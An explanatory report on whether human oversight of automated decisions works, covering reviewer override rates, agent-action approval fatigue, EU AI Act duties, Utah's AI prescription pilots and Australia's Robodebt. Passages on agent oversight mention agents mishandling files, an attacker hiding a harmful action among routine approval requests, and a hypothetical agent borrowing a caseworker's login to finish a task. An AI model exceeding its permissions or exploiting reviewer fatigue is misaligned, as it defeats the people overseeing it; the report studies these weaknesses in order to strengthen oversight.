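Offices A and B both report a rate of 2 percent, although A has a good system and careful reviewers, while B has a bad system and reviewers who miss most of its errors. Offices C and D also have the same rate as each other, but review increases errors by more than half in C and reduces them by more than half in D.

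Real override rates are just as ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising their own judgment. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, says a high override rate could result from a poorly calibrated system, inadequate training or a confusing interface.

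DLA Piper suggests also tracking error detection, successful appeals, reaction times and disagreement between reviewers. The override rate is still worth recording, since a sudden fall might mean reviewers have stopped challenging the system's decisions. But a manager shouldn't set a target for it, because reviewers can meet the target by overturning correct decisions.

Records of what reviewers do are similarly limited, because they can expose a bad check, such as 40 approvals in two minutes, but can't establish that a check was good. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding assistant while sensors tracked their gaze and software logged their actions. When the assistant's code contained a defect that caused no visible failure, participants often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic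 checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. They readily identified the problem when the code visibly failed. Errors in benefits decisions are rarely that visible, because a wrongful refusal produces the same kind of letter as a correct one.

### What a regulator can verify

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override a system, but Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can mostly observe procedure, such as whether an office has appointed and trained someone. Bauer calls procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override. That ability also decays when the system works well.

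Bauer proposes that a provider promise in its contract to pay if its service fails. A large enough promise would show customers that the provider has people able to step in. Bauer, the founder of a compliance firm, presents this as a formal model and knows of no court that has yet recognised the legal interest on which it depends.

The pledge would work poorly for benefits, where most failures are never discovered. In Bauer's model, full compensation requires a pledge of at least the loss divided by the probability that someone establishes the failure. In the benefits office that corrects only 400 of its 2,500 wrongful refusals on appeal, that probability is 16 percent, so the pledge would have to be more than six times the loss. Bauer estimates that English courts have historically enforced pledges of about four times the loss.

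*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) considers two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist can easily confirm that there is a stop button, but may approve oversight that doesn't work. An experiment can measure whether reviewers detect bad outputs, but it needs specialists, its results may not apply to another office, and nobody knows how often to repeat it after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough.

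It would be better to decide when to run an experiment based on the stakes, because an office whose reviewers catch nothing can still get perfectly clear results on a checklist. Seeded errors are also a partial reply to Bauer, since a regulator that supplied the test cases and saw the results would be observing ability as well as procedure. The office shouldn't choose the cases itself, because it would have a strong incentive to choose easy ones.

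### Approving an AI agent's actions

Reviewing is even harder when the system is an AI agent, which carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as opening files, changing records and sending messages. If the benefits office's agent took 12 actions per claim, someone would have to approve 1.2 million actions a year. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take 10,000 hours, more time than reviewing every claim for 5 minutes, and nobody would have considered any claim as a whole.

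People asked to approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure, like an override rate, doesn't show whether users read them. Anthropic also commissioned what amounts to a seeded-error test, in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

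An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers had caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having them approve commands as well would have raised the share blocked by about 0.6 percentage points.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the automated check would block. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6 percent is too low for a safeguard, and its fall during long sessions supports limits on workload. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

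*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Developers therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a reason to give an agent more freedom. Approval requests can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave them too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

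Sending a human reviewer fewer requests might make a system safer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then tires. When she received all 125 actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when she received about two thirds of them. An attacker could exploit her fatigue by hiding one harmful action among dozens of routine ones. These results depend on Turan's assumptions about how people tire, so they still need to be tested with human reviewers.

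The usual proposal is to ask people only about actions that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible and how damaging they are. It always blocks some, automatically allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. The benefits office could forbid its agent to change its own permissions, let it read files and draft letters, and require approval before it stops a payment or changes a bank account. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has similarly argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some designs instead bundle related actions into one request.

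These proposals rest mostly on engineering judgement. One weakness is that a series of small actions can do something that none of them does alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Asking a person to approve the whole plan might help. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. They may examine plans more carefully or just have stronger preferences about them, and the rejection rate can't show how many bad plans they caught.

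Hsu and colleagues, in a working draft, propose a stricter test of whether a person is really approving an agent's actions. The logs must show that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers approve by reflex, the organisation must classify the agent as one that handles the whole task and involves a person only when it asks for help, regardless of the software settings. Hsu and colleagues also suggest inserting wrong proposals, and intercepting them before they take effect, to measure how many the reviewers catch. The benefits office should require this measurement before it counts an agent's decisions to stop payments as human decisions, because a reviewer can take her time, edit the letter and still miss that the family was entitled to the money.

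## Whether a system's abilities can be stated in advance

If an office can't count on its reviewers to catch most errors, it has to know beforehand where its system makes them. A software company could truthfully advertise the system in the hypothetical benefits office as 95 percent accurate without mentioning that it gets 32 percent of hardship claims wrong.

### What a usable statement contains

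Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use, and sets out what those instructions must contain. The table compares the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, with what the benefits office would need to know.

| Part of the statement | Example at the benefits office | What Article 13 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decides claims for one income-based benefit | The "intended purpose" |
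| People and conditions tested | 20,000 claims from 2025, nearly all from people paid monthly | Information on input, training and test data, "when appropriate" |
| Error rates | Wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, separately, for each kind of claim and claimant | The expected accuracy and how the provider measured it; results for particular groups "when appropriate" |
| Known failures | Overstates weekly pay in months with five paydays | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lower accuracy or endanger health, safety or rights |
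| Operating limits | No claims with foreign income | "Limitations of performance", in general terms |
| Behaviour outside the limits | Stops and passes the claim to a caseworker | Nothing specific, though the required account of human oversight may cover it |

Article 13 covers known failures well, and also covers risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. It is weaker on error rates because it doesn't specify which measures providers must use. Suppose two systems each make 800 errors in 80,000 decisions. The first makes 700 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful payments, and the second makes 100 wrongful refusals and 700 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal does five units of harm and a wrongful payment does one, the first system does 3,600 units of harm and the second does 1,200. Yet both providers could truthfully report 99 percent accuracy.

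The words "when appropriate" also leave the provider a lot of discretion. If the provider never tested the system separately on weekly-paid claimants, it has no figure to report for them, and Article 13 alone doesn't clearly require it to produce one.

The gap in the last row can be dangerous. The EDPS points out that all technology has design limits. Carmakers, for instance, assume that people will drive in temperatures fit for human life. But an automated system may keep operating beyond its limits. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot crashed fatally after failing to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, a kind of scene that was rare in its training data. The EDPS concludes that telling operators about a system's limits isn't enough, and that the system should have safeguards to keep it within them.

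According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the article takes effect in December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for benefits systems. Until then, an office has to get this information by contract. DLA Piper advises buyers to obtain a description of the system's known failure modes and foreseeable misuse, and to compare the provider's description with how their own staff will use the system.

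### Deciding the clear cases and passing on the rest

An office can let a system decide only the claims for which the system's confidence is highest and leave the rest to staff, so the office doesn't have to accept or reject the system as a whole.

Since each score estimates the chance that a claimant is entitled, the office could have the system pay claimants who score above 0.97, refuse those who score below 0.03 and send the rest to a caseworker. If the scores are calibrated, each automatic decision would have less than a 3 percent chance of being wrong.

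Suppose this rule leaves the system with 80,000 of the 100,000 claims, and it gets 1 percent of them, or 800, wrong. Caseworkers get all 10,000 hardship claims and the 10,000 most doubtful routine ones. At 20 minutes each, these take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four full-time posts. If the system decided these claims too, it would get 4,200 of them wrong, or 21 percent, bringing its total to 5,000 errors. Caseworkers reduce that total as long as they get fewer than 21 percent of their claims wrong. If they get 10 percent wrong, they make 2,000 errors, and the office's total falls to 2,800.

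The office can move the cut-offs, but it has to pay for the result. Deferring 40,000 claims would take about eight posts.

All of this fails if the system is overconfident, because it will then decide claims that it should have deferred to staff. Staff who see only the deferred claims would not notice these errors, but the office can detect them by having caseworkers determine the right answers for 2,000 automatic decisions drawn at random. At an error rate of 1 percent, they should find about 20 errors, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 30. If they find 60, the true rate is probably near 3 percent, and the system is making about 2,400 errors in its 80,000 decisions rather than 800.

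Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a case falls within the system's limits. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities. In a month with five paydays, a weekly-paid claimant can look well over the income limit, and the system may give her a score of 0.01 and refuse her claim. The office therefore needs fixed rules as well as cut-offs, such as a rule that every weekly-paid claim goes to a caseworker whatever its score. It can write such a rule only for a weakness that somebody has already found, so the list of known failures is worth insisting on.

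### How many tests a promise needs

A provider may report that its tests found no rare but serious failures. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tests it ran.

Suppose a provider promises that its system wrongly cuts off a household less than once in 1,000 decisions. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below some value, the tester needs enough tests that a system failing at that rate would pass them all only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

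A run of 300 tests without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, which is ten times the rate the provider promised. Supporting the provider's promise of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,750 if one fails. If caseworkers need 20 minutes to establish the right answer for each test case, 3,000 cases take 1,000 hours. A national agency or its supplier could manage that, but it is a lot for a small town council.

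The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble real claims. A provider that makes 3,000 test cases by changing the names and dates in 30 old files has tested only 30 situations. The result also applies only to the mix of people tested, so a promise about weekly-paid claimants needs 3,000 error-free tests on that group.

It is impractical to run the three million realistic tests needed to show that a failure happens less than once in a million decisions. Where a failure that rare would still be intolerable, the office has to limit the damage, for example by giving every household a month's notice before payments stop.

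### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah applies several of these ideas to medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, but only with the consent of the agency that regulates the industry. In October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing first prescriptions for acne under such an agreement.

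ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system with a narrow task. It can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. It can't prescribe oral drugs, and it doesn't cover severe acne. Patients must be adults in Utah, and they verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles.

Supervision loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's blog post:

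1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation.

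ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. Before each move to a new stage, the company must show 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval.

These gates are weaker than they look. A system whose true rate of agreement is only 93 percent would still score 95 or more out of 100 about 29 percent of the time. If a treatment seriously harmed 1 patient in 200, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients was harmed, and an 8 percent chance that none of the first 500 was. Physicians should also stop the worst prescriptions in the first stage, so an absence of harm partly reflects their work. They can also agree with a wrong prescription, particularly when they see the machine's prescription before reaching their own judgment. The company's figure,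 that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases, has the same weakness.

Small samples are even less informative about the groups within them. If five of the first 100 patients had dark skin and all five did well, the failure rate for dark-skinned patients could still be as high as 45 percent.

The pilot is reasonable anyway, mainly because a bad choice of acne cream seldom does much damage. Its narrow scope protects patients more than the tests do, but some of the limits on that scope are easier to enforce than others. An identity check can establish that a patient is over 18 without relying on the prescribing model. But someone or something has to judge whether acne is severe, and if the system does this from the face scan, it is responsible for enforcing one of its own limits.

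Another Utah pilot has stricter gates. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, whose system renews prescriptions, to reach more than 98 percent agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests, which a physician checks before they go to the pharmacy. On the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards, agreement must exceed 99 percent. The system can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of 98.5 percent would pass the first gate about two thirds of the time, but the second only about 7 percent of the time. Raising the threshold makes sense because the larger sample can support a stricter test and the system is about to get more freedom. Legion's system must also pass a patient to a clinician at once if the patient asks or if it detects certain dangers, such as signs of suicidality or pregnancy.

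High agreement with doctors is no use if the statement of a system's abilities describes the wrong task. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to immediately suspend an earlier pilot in which a system from Doctronic renewed prescriptions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. A system could match doctors on every renewal form and still leave out this assessment, which is part of the purpose of a renewal visit. The board also objected that the state hadn't consulted it. Nolla says it worked with the board before its own launch.

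Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes Utah's draft general rules, posted on 24 November, which would sort clinical systems by what they do before a clinician decides. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, a "directive" one acts first under an approved written protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" one diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Nolla's software would seem to count as assistive for its first 100 patients and then change class, although nobody had altered it. A statement of what a system can do therefore also needs to include who checks the system.

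Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state that approves the system can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She said it is an open question whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### When the claimants or the software change

Even an accurate statement of a system's abilities can go out of date when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a recession raises hardship claims at the benefits office from 10 to 20 percent of the total. The system still gets 2 percent of routine claims and 32 percent of hardship claims wrong, but its overall error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent. An office with an error rate for each kind of claim could work out the new overall rate before the recession arrived, while an office with only the overall figure could not.

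Separate figures don't help with people unlike anyone in the tests. If many claimants start working through apps that pay them daily, none of the stated rates apply to them. The office can watch for this by comparing new claims with the tested ones, for instance on how often people are paid, and by tracking the share of claims that the system defers. A sudden rise in deferrals is a warning, but deferrals won't rise if the system assigns high confidence to wrong answers about these claimants.

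A system's abilities can also change when its software is updated. Chichet reports in *AI in UK Public Services* that the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's question-answering service, rose from 76 percent in early benchmarks to 90 percent in later testing. Some answers could still have got worse. If both versions had been tested on the same 100 questions, the newer one would have got 10 wrong, and the older one might have got all 10 of those right. A benefits office that had learned which questions to double-check would have to learn this again for the newer version.

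Article 13 partly addresses this problem by requiring the instructions to describe the maintenance the system needs, including software updates, and any changes the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system. DLA Piper adds that updating or retraining a system may require the deployer to retrain its staff and revise its oversight rules and risk assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and its partners binds Nolla for 12 months to the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs, which gives it a reason to test an update even if the protocol's wording remains accurate.

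The simplest precaution is to attach a version number to every statement about what the system can do, and rerun the tests when the number changes. Once caseworkers have settled the right answers to 3,000 test claims, running a new version on them costs almost nothing. The office should keep the claims secret from the provider, which may otherwise tune the system to them. The office also has to revise the answers when the benefit rules change.

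### Models with no fixed task

A general-purpose model can draft a letter, summarise a medical report or recommend a refusal, depending on what someone types. Its provider can't list the people and conditions it will be used for, so there is no population from which to draw 3,000 test cases. Scores on standard benchmarks can't replace such a test, because the office wants to know how well the model handles the office's own claims.

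Even a single task can be too broad to describe well. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a service of the UK's National Health Service used, had to deal with any complaint a patient typed in. The EDPS recounts that in 2018 the health regulator raised concerns about its safety, including that it had failed to detect heart attacks and had suggested that a woman with a breast lump might have "hysteria". Current models are far better at diagnosis, but it is still difficult to describe in advance every complaint they might face.

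An office that can't state a model's abilities in advance can often describe its use instead. It fixes the instructions, the data the model may see and the outputs it may give, then tests them together as one system. Nolla's software can't create new treatments, so it is possible to review each one it might choose. The benefits office could measure a useful error rate for a general model limited to "pay" or "pass to a caseworker" on one type of claim, but not for the same model with a free text box and access to the payment system. These limits remove much of the flexibility the office may have bought the model for.

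Microsoft has tried a different approach with its own models, prescribing how they should behave when they can't properly do what someone has asked. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI released its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft, on 14 September 2026 and means it to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

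Suppose the benefits office tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of claims, but the agent doesn't have permission to open the tax register. Under the draft, it should report that it can't finish rather than borrow a caseworker's login or guess the claimants' incomes. This is deferral for a system without a list of tasks, and its advantage is that nobody needs to foresee every obstacle the agent will meet.

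But a code describes what a company wants its models to do, not what they do, and Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it was published. The office would still want evidence, for example from trials in which the model can finish only by breaking a rule. The rule of three applies to these trials as well, so 300 without a violation would still leave room for a violation rate of almost 1 percent. An agent that takes more than a million actions a year could commit many violations at that rate, even if only a small share of its actions meet such an obstacle. The trials are also informative only if the model behaves in them as it does at work. And when the agent leaves a task unfinished rather than break a rule, this helps claimants only if somebody picks the task up. If it reports 2,000 unfinished claims to a mailbox that nobody reads, those families will keep waiting.

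### What an official has to ask about the system

Suppose a provider does write a good statement. An official who signs decisions may still never read it. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that British public law may already oblige public authorities to find out whether a system is suitable and reliable before they rely on it. (He is not the Aziz Huq who defended a right to well-calibrated machine decisions.)

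The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, in northern England. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones. After an election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

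A British caseworker who relies on a score may likewise know that the system gave a claimant 0.1 but not whether anyone has tested it on people who are paid weekly. Samiul Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the duty of reasonable inquiry covers the system as well as the facts of the case. How far it extends depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. His argument is useful because the duty still applies when a person takes a meaningful part in the decision and the UK's four safeguards for automated decisions therefore do not apply.

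A breach of this duty is hard to prove, though. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the court held that the choice of inquiries is mainly up to the authority. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. An authority that had read the provider's claim of 95 percent accuracy and asked nothing else might well pass that test. A 2019 ruling helps claimants somewhat, because it held that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. That would help more in hardship claims than in routine ones.

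The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for decisions to which AI contributes significantly, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system may become central to a rational decision. Huq is right in principle, but a claimant would have to show the court that the missing information was central, and she usually knows less about the system than the authority does. Craig's approach would give her a better chance when her fundamental rights are at stake.

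The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that they may struggle to defend their decisions under the Tameside principle if they can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave a lecture on where judicial review is and isn't yet suited to scrutinising AI.

The duty binds public authorities, so a bank or an employer doesn't owe it. It doesn't require providers to disclose anything, and Britain has no general equivalent of Article 13. But an authority can still refuse to buy a system if its maker won't give error rates for the people it will be used to assess. If the authority buys the system anyway, it does so knowing that the maker refused to provide them.

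## Whether unintended consequences can be foreseen

A provider's error rates measure how often a system gets test claims wrong. The benefits office can't tell from them what will happen to the families affected by the errors, or how caseworkers and claimants will behave once the system is running. An unintended consequence is a harmful effect that a system's makers and users didn't aim for, whether or not they could have foreseen it. In some of the best-documented failures, somebody knew about the harm in advance, although the phrase can suggest that nobody could have known.

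### Four kinds of unintended consequence

**Ignored errors.** Suppose the software company's list of known failures includes an error that overstates weekly pay in months with five paydays. The office's project manager reads the list and learns that a fix will take six months, but she launches the system anyway because the minister has already announced a date. Nobody wanted families to lose money in months with five paydays, but the office could foresee that they would.

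**Errors concentrated on one group.** Suppose 2,000 of the office's 100,000 claimants have names spelled differently in two official registers. The system can't match their records, treats their income as unproven and wrongly refuses 800 of them, or 40 percent. It gets 4,200 of the other 98,000 claims wrong, or about 4 percent. The overall error rate is still 5 percent, so the office will find the problem only if it thinks to compare error rates between claimants whose names match across the registers and those whose names don't.

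People may change their behaviour in response to an automated system. If claimants hear that declaring a few hours of casual work sends a claim to a caseworker and delays it by six weeks, some will turn the work down and others will take it without declaring it. A caseworker who knows which answers trigger a refusal may start choosing answers that don't, which helps her claimants but corrupts the data for the next version of the system.

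**Feedback and scale.** Two districts might each have 10,000 claimants, with 2 percent of claims fraudulent in both. The office checks 600 claims in the north and 400 in the south, and finds 12 and 8 frauds. A system trained on these counts rates northerners as riskier, so the next year the office checks 800 claims in the north and 200 in the south, and finds 16 and 4. The north now seems to have four times as much fraud, although the rate is still 2 percent in both districts. Scale alone can also do harm, for example if the office sends 20,000 refusals in one morning but its telephone line can take only 500 calls a day.

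Some unintended consequences are easier to foresee than others. Someone has already foreseen an ignored error, and the right test can find errors concentrated on a group. Before launch, the office can only make an informed guess about behaviour and feedback.

### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Most private employers therefore don't have to carry out an assessment, even though the Act treats hiring software as high-risk.

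The assessment has six parts. The benefits office could fill in each of them badly or well.

| Required content | Empty answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | "Supports claims handling" | Refusal letters go out the same night, and payments stop the next day |
| How long and how often | "Ongoing" | Every working day from 1 March, about 400 claims a day |
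| The people likely to be affected | "Claimants" | People with irregular pay, people whose names differ between registers, and their children |
| The specific risks of harm to them | "Possible inaccuracy" | A family wrongly refused may miss its rent within a month |
| How people will oversee the system | "A human is in the loop" | Two caseworkers independently review each hardship claim; reviewers caught 40 of 100 seeded errors |
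| What the deployer will do if harm occurs | "A complaints procedure exists" | Payments restart within two days of a complaint, and a named manager can halt all refusals |

The office must send the assessment's results to the authority that supervises AI products, and update the assessment when something in it changes. Article 27 doesn't require the office to consult claimants or wait for approval.

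The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that delayed the Act's high-risk duties, also changed Article 27. A deployer may now copy or cross-reference parts of its data protection assessment where they overlap with the assessment Article 27 requires. This saves work, but an office may be tempted to reuse text about data security when it should be considering whether people could be evicted. The amendment also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so a benefits office that installs one just before the duties start in December 2027 could run it for more than two years before it has to comply. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a European group that works on civil-society law, warned that providers of non-compliant systems would probably rush them to market before the duties began.

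### Other ways to look for harm before launch

The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation describes what it will do with the data, considers whether this is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people and sets out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted a standard template for these assessments, which it announced in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The GDPR assessment covers less of what happens to people after a decision than the assessment required by Article 27 of the AI Act. But it applies to any software that handles personal data in a risky way, including simple rule-based software that the AI Act leaves out.

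Neither assessment tells an office how to think of harms it hasn't noticed. Safety engineers have methods for this. In one that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, a team lists the actions a system can take and asks how each could be dangerous. For the action "stop payment", the team would consider four possibilities:

- the office doesn't stop a payment that it should stop;
- it stops a payment that it shouldn't;
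- it stops a payment at the wrong time, such as before the claimant can answer a letter; or
- it keeps a payment stopped for too long, such as for a month after the claimant has sent proof.

The team then works backwards to find out how each could happen. If letters take five days to arrive and the system waits three days for an answer, every claimant will miss the deadline. No accuracy test would reveal this, because the system is doing what its makers intended.

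The team can only trace causes that its members can imagine, which is the main reason to consult the people affected. A casual cleaner could quickly tell the office that she never knows her hours in advance. The office should ask before it signs the contract, pay people for their time, and record what it changed as a result. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public bodies, sets out a five-phase assessment for deployers.

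Finally, the office can run the system alongside its caseworkers, with only the caseworkers' decisions taking effect. Suppose the two separately decide the same 25,000 claims over three months and disagree on 1,500. Experienced staff work out the right answer to all of these, and to 500 of the claims on which the two agreed, since both may have relied on the same inaccurate register. At 20 minutes per claim, this takes about 670 hours. The office then compares error rates between groups of claimants.

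Parallel running is good at finding concentrated errors. It can't reveal changes in behaviour, because nobody responds to decisions that have no effect. To detect such changes, the office could launch the system in one district and compare that district with a similar one that still uses the old process.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme whose debt notices staff often approved without proper review, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry.

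Australia had long compared welfare records with tax records. Until Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches before claiming that anyone owed money, and they reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report in the legal blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Witnesses told a Senate inquiry that Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe the money (Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*).

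Extracts published by Self-Employed Australia describe the method, known as income averaging:

1. The agency compared the income that an employer had reported to the tax office with the income that the recipient had declared each fortnight.
2. If the figures differed, it asked the recipient to explain.
3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the agency divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in a period, often the period of employment that the employer had given.
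4. For every fortnight in which the average exceeded what she could earn without losing benefit, it treated her as overpaid and raised a debt.

This example uses an invented recipient and simplified benefit rules. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above A$100 in that fortnight. She earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully declares no income and receives 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, all of which she is entitled to.

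Her employer reported A$26,000 and gave the whole year as her period of employment. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight. The agency concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850, although she owes nothing. If the agency asks whether she earned A$26,000 that year and she truthfully says yes, her answer confirms the false debt.

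Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed the data for the robodebt commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide. One casual worker told an Australian Senate committee that the benefits agency had told her to guess her earnings for the fortnight. She did, and later received a large debt that she could not get removed with her payslips, according to extracts in barnoldlaw (2022).

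The agency raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### What the government knew

The government had several warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging of this kind wouldn't comply with the law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the commission's report, recounts that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and he told the ANU Reporter that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

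Tribunals also ruled against the method many times. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite these rulings and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the government didn't appeal them, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

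The scheme stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. That month, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government consented to a Federal Court order that averaged income by itself couldn't establish a debt. It later refunded about A$750 million and paid A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In October 2022 a new government dropped reviews of the debts of another 197,000 people. Parliament apologised in August 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

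The commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The government accepted all but one, at least in principle, and in late 2024 it consulted the public on a legal framework for automated decisions. Examining individual responsibility took longer, and in March 2026 the country's anti-corruption body published *Operation Myrtleford*, its investigation of six people the commission had referred to it.

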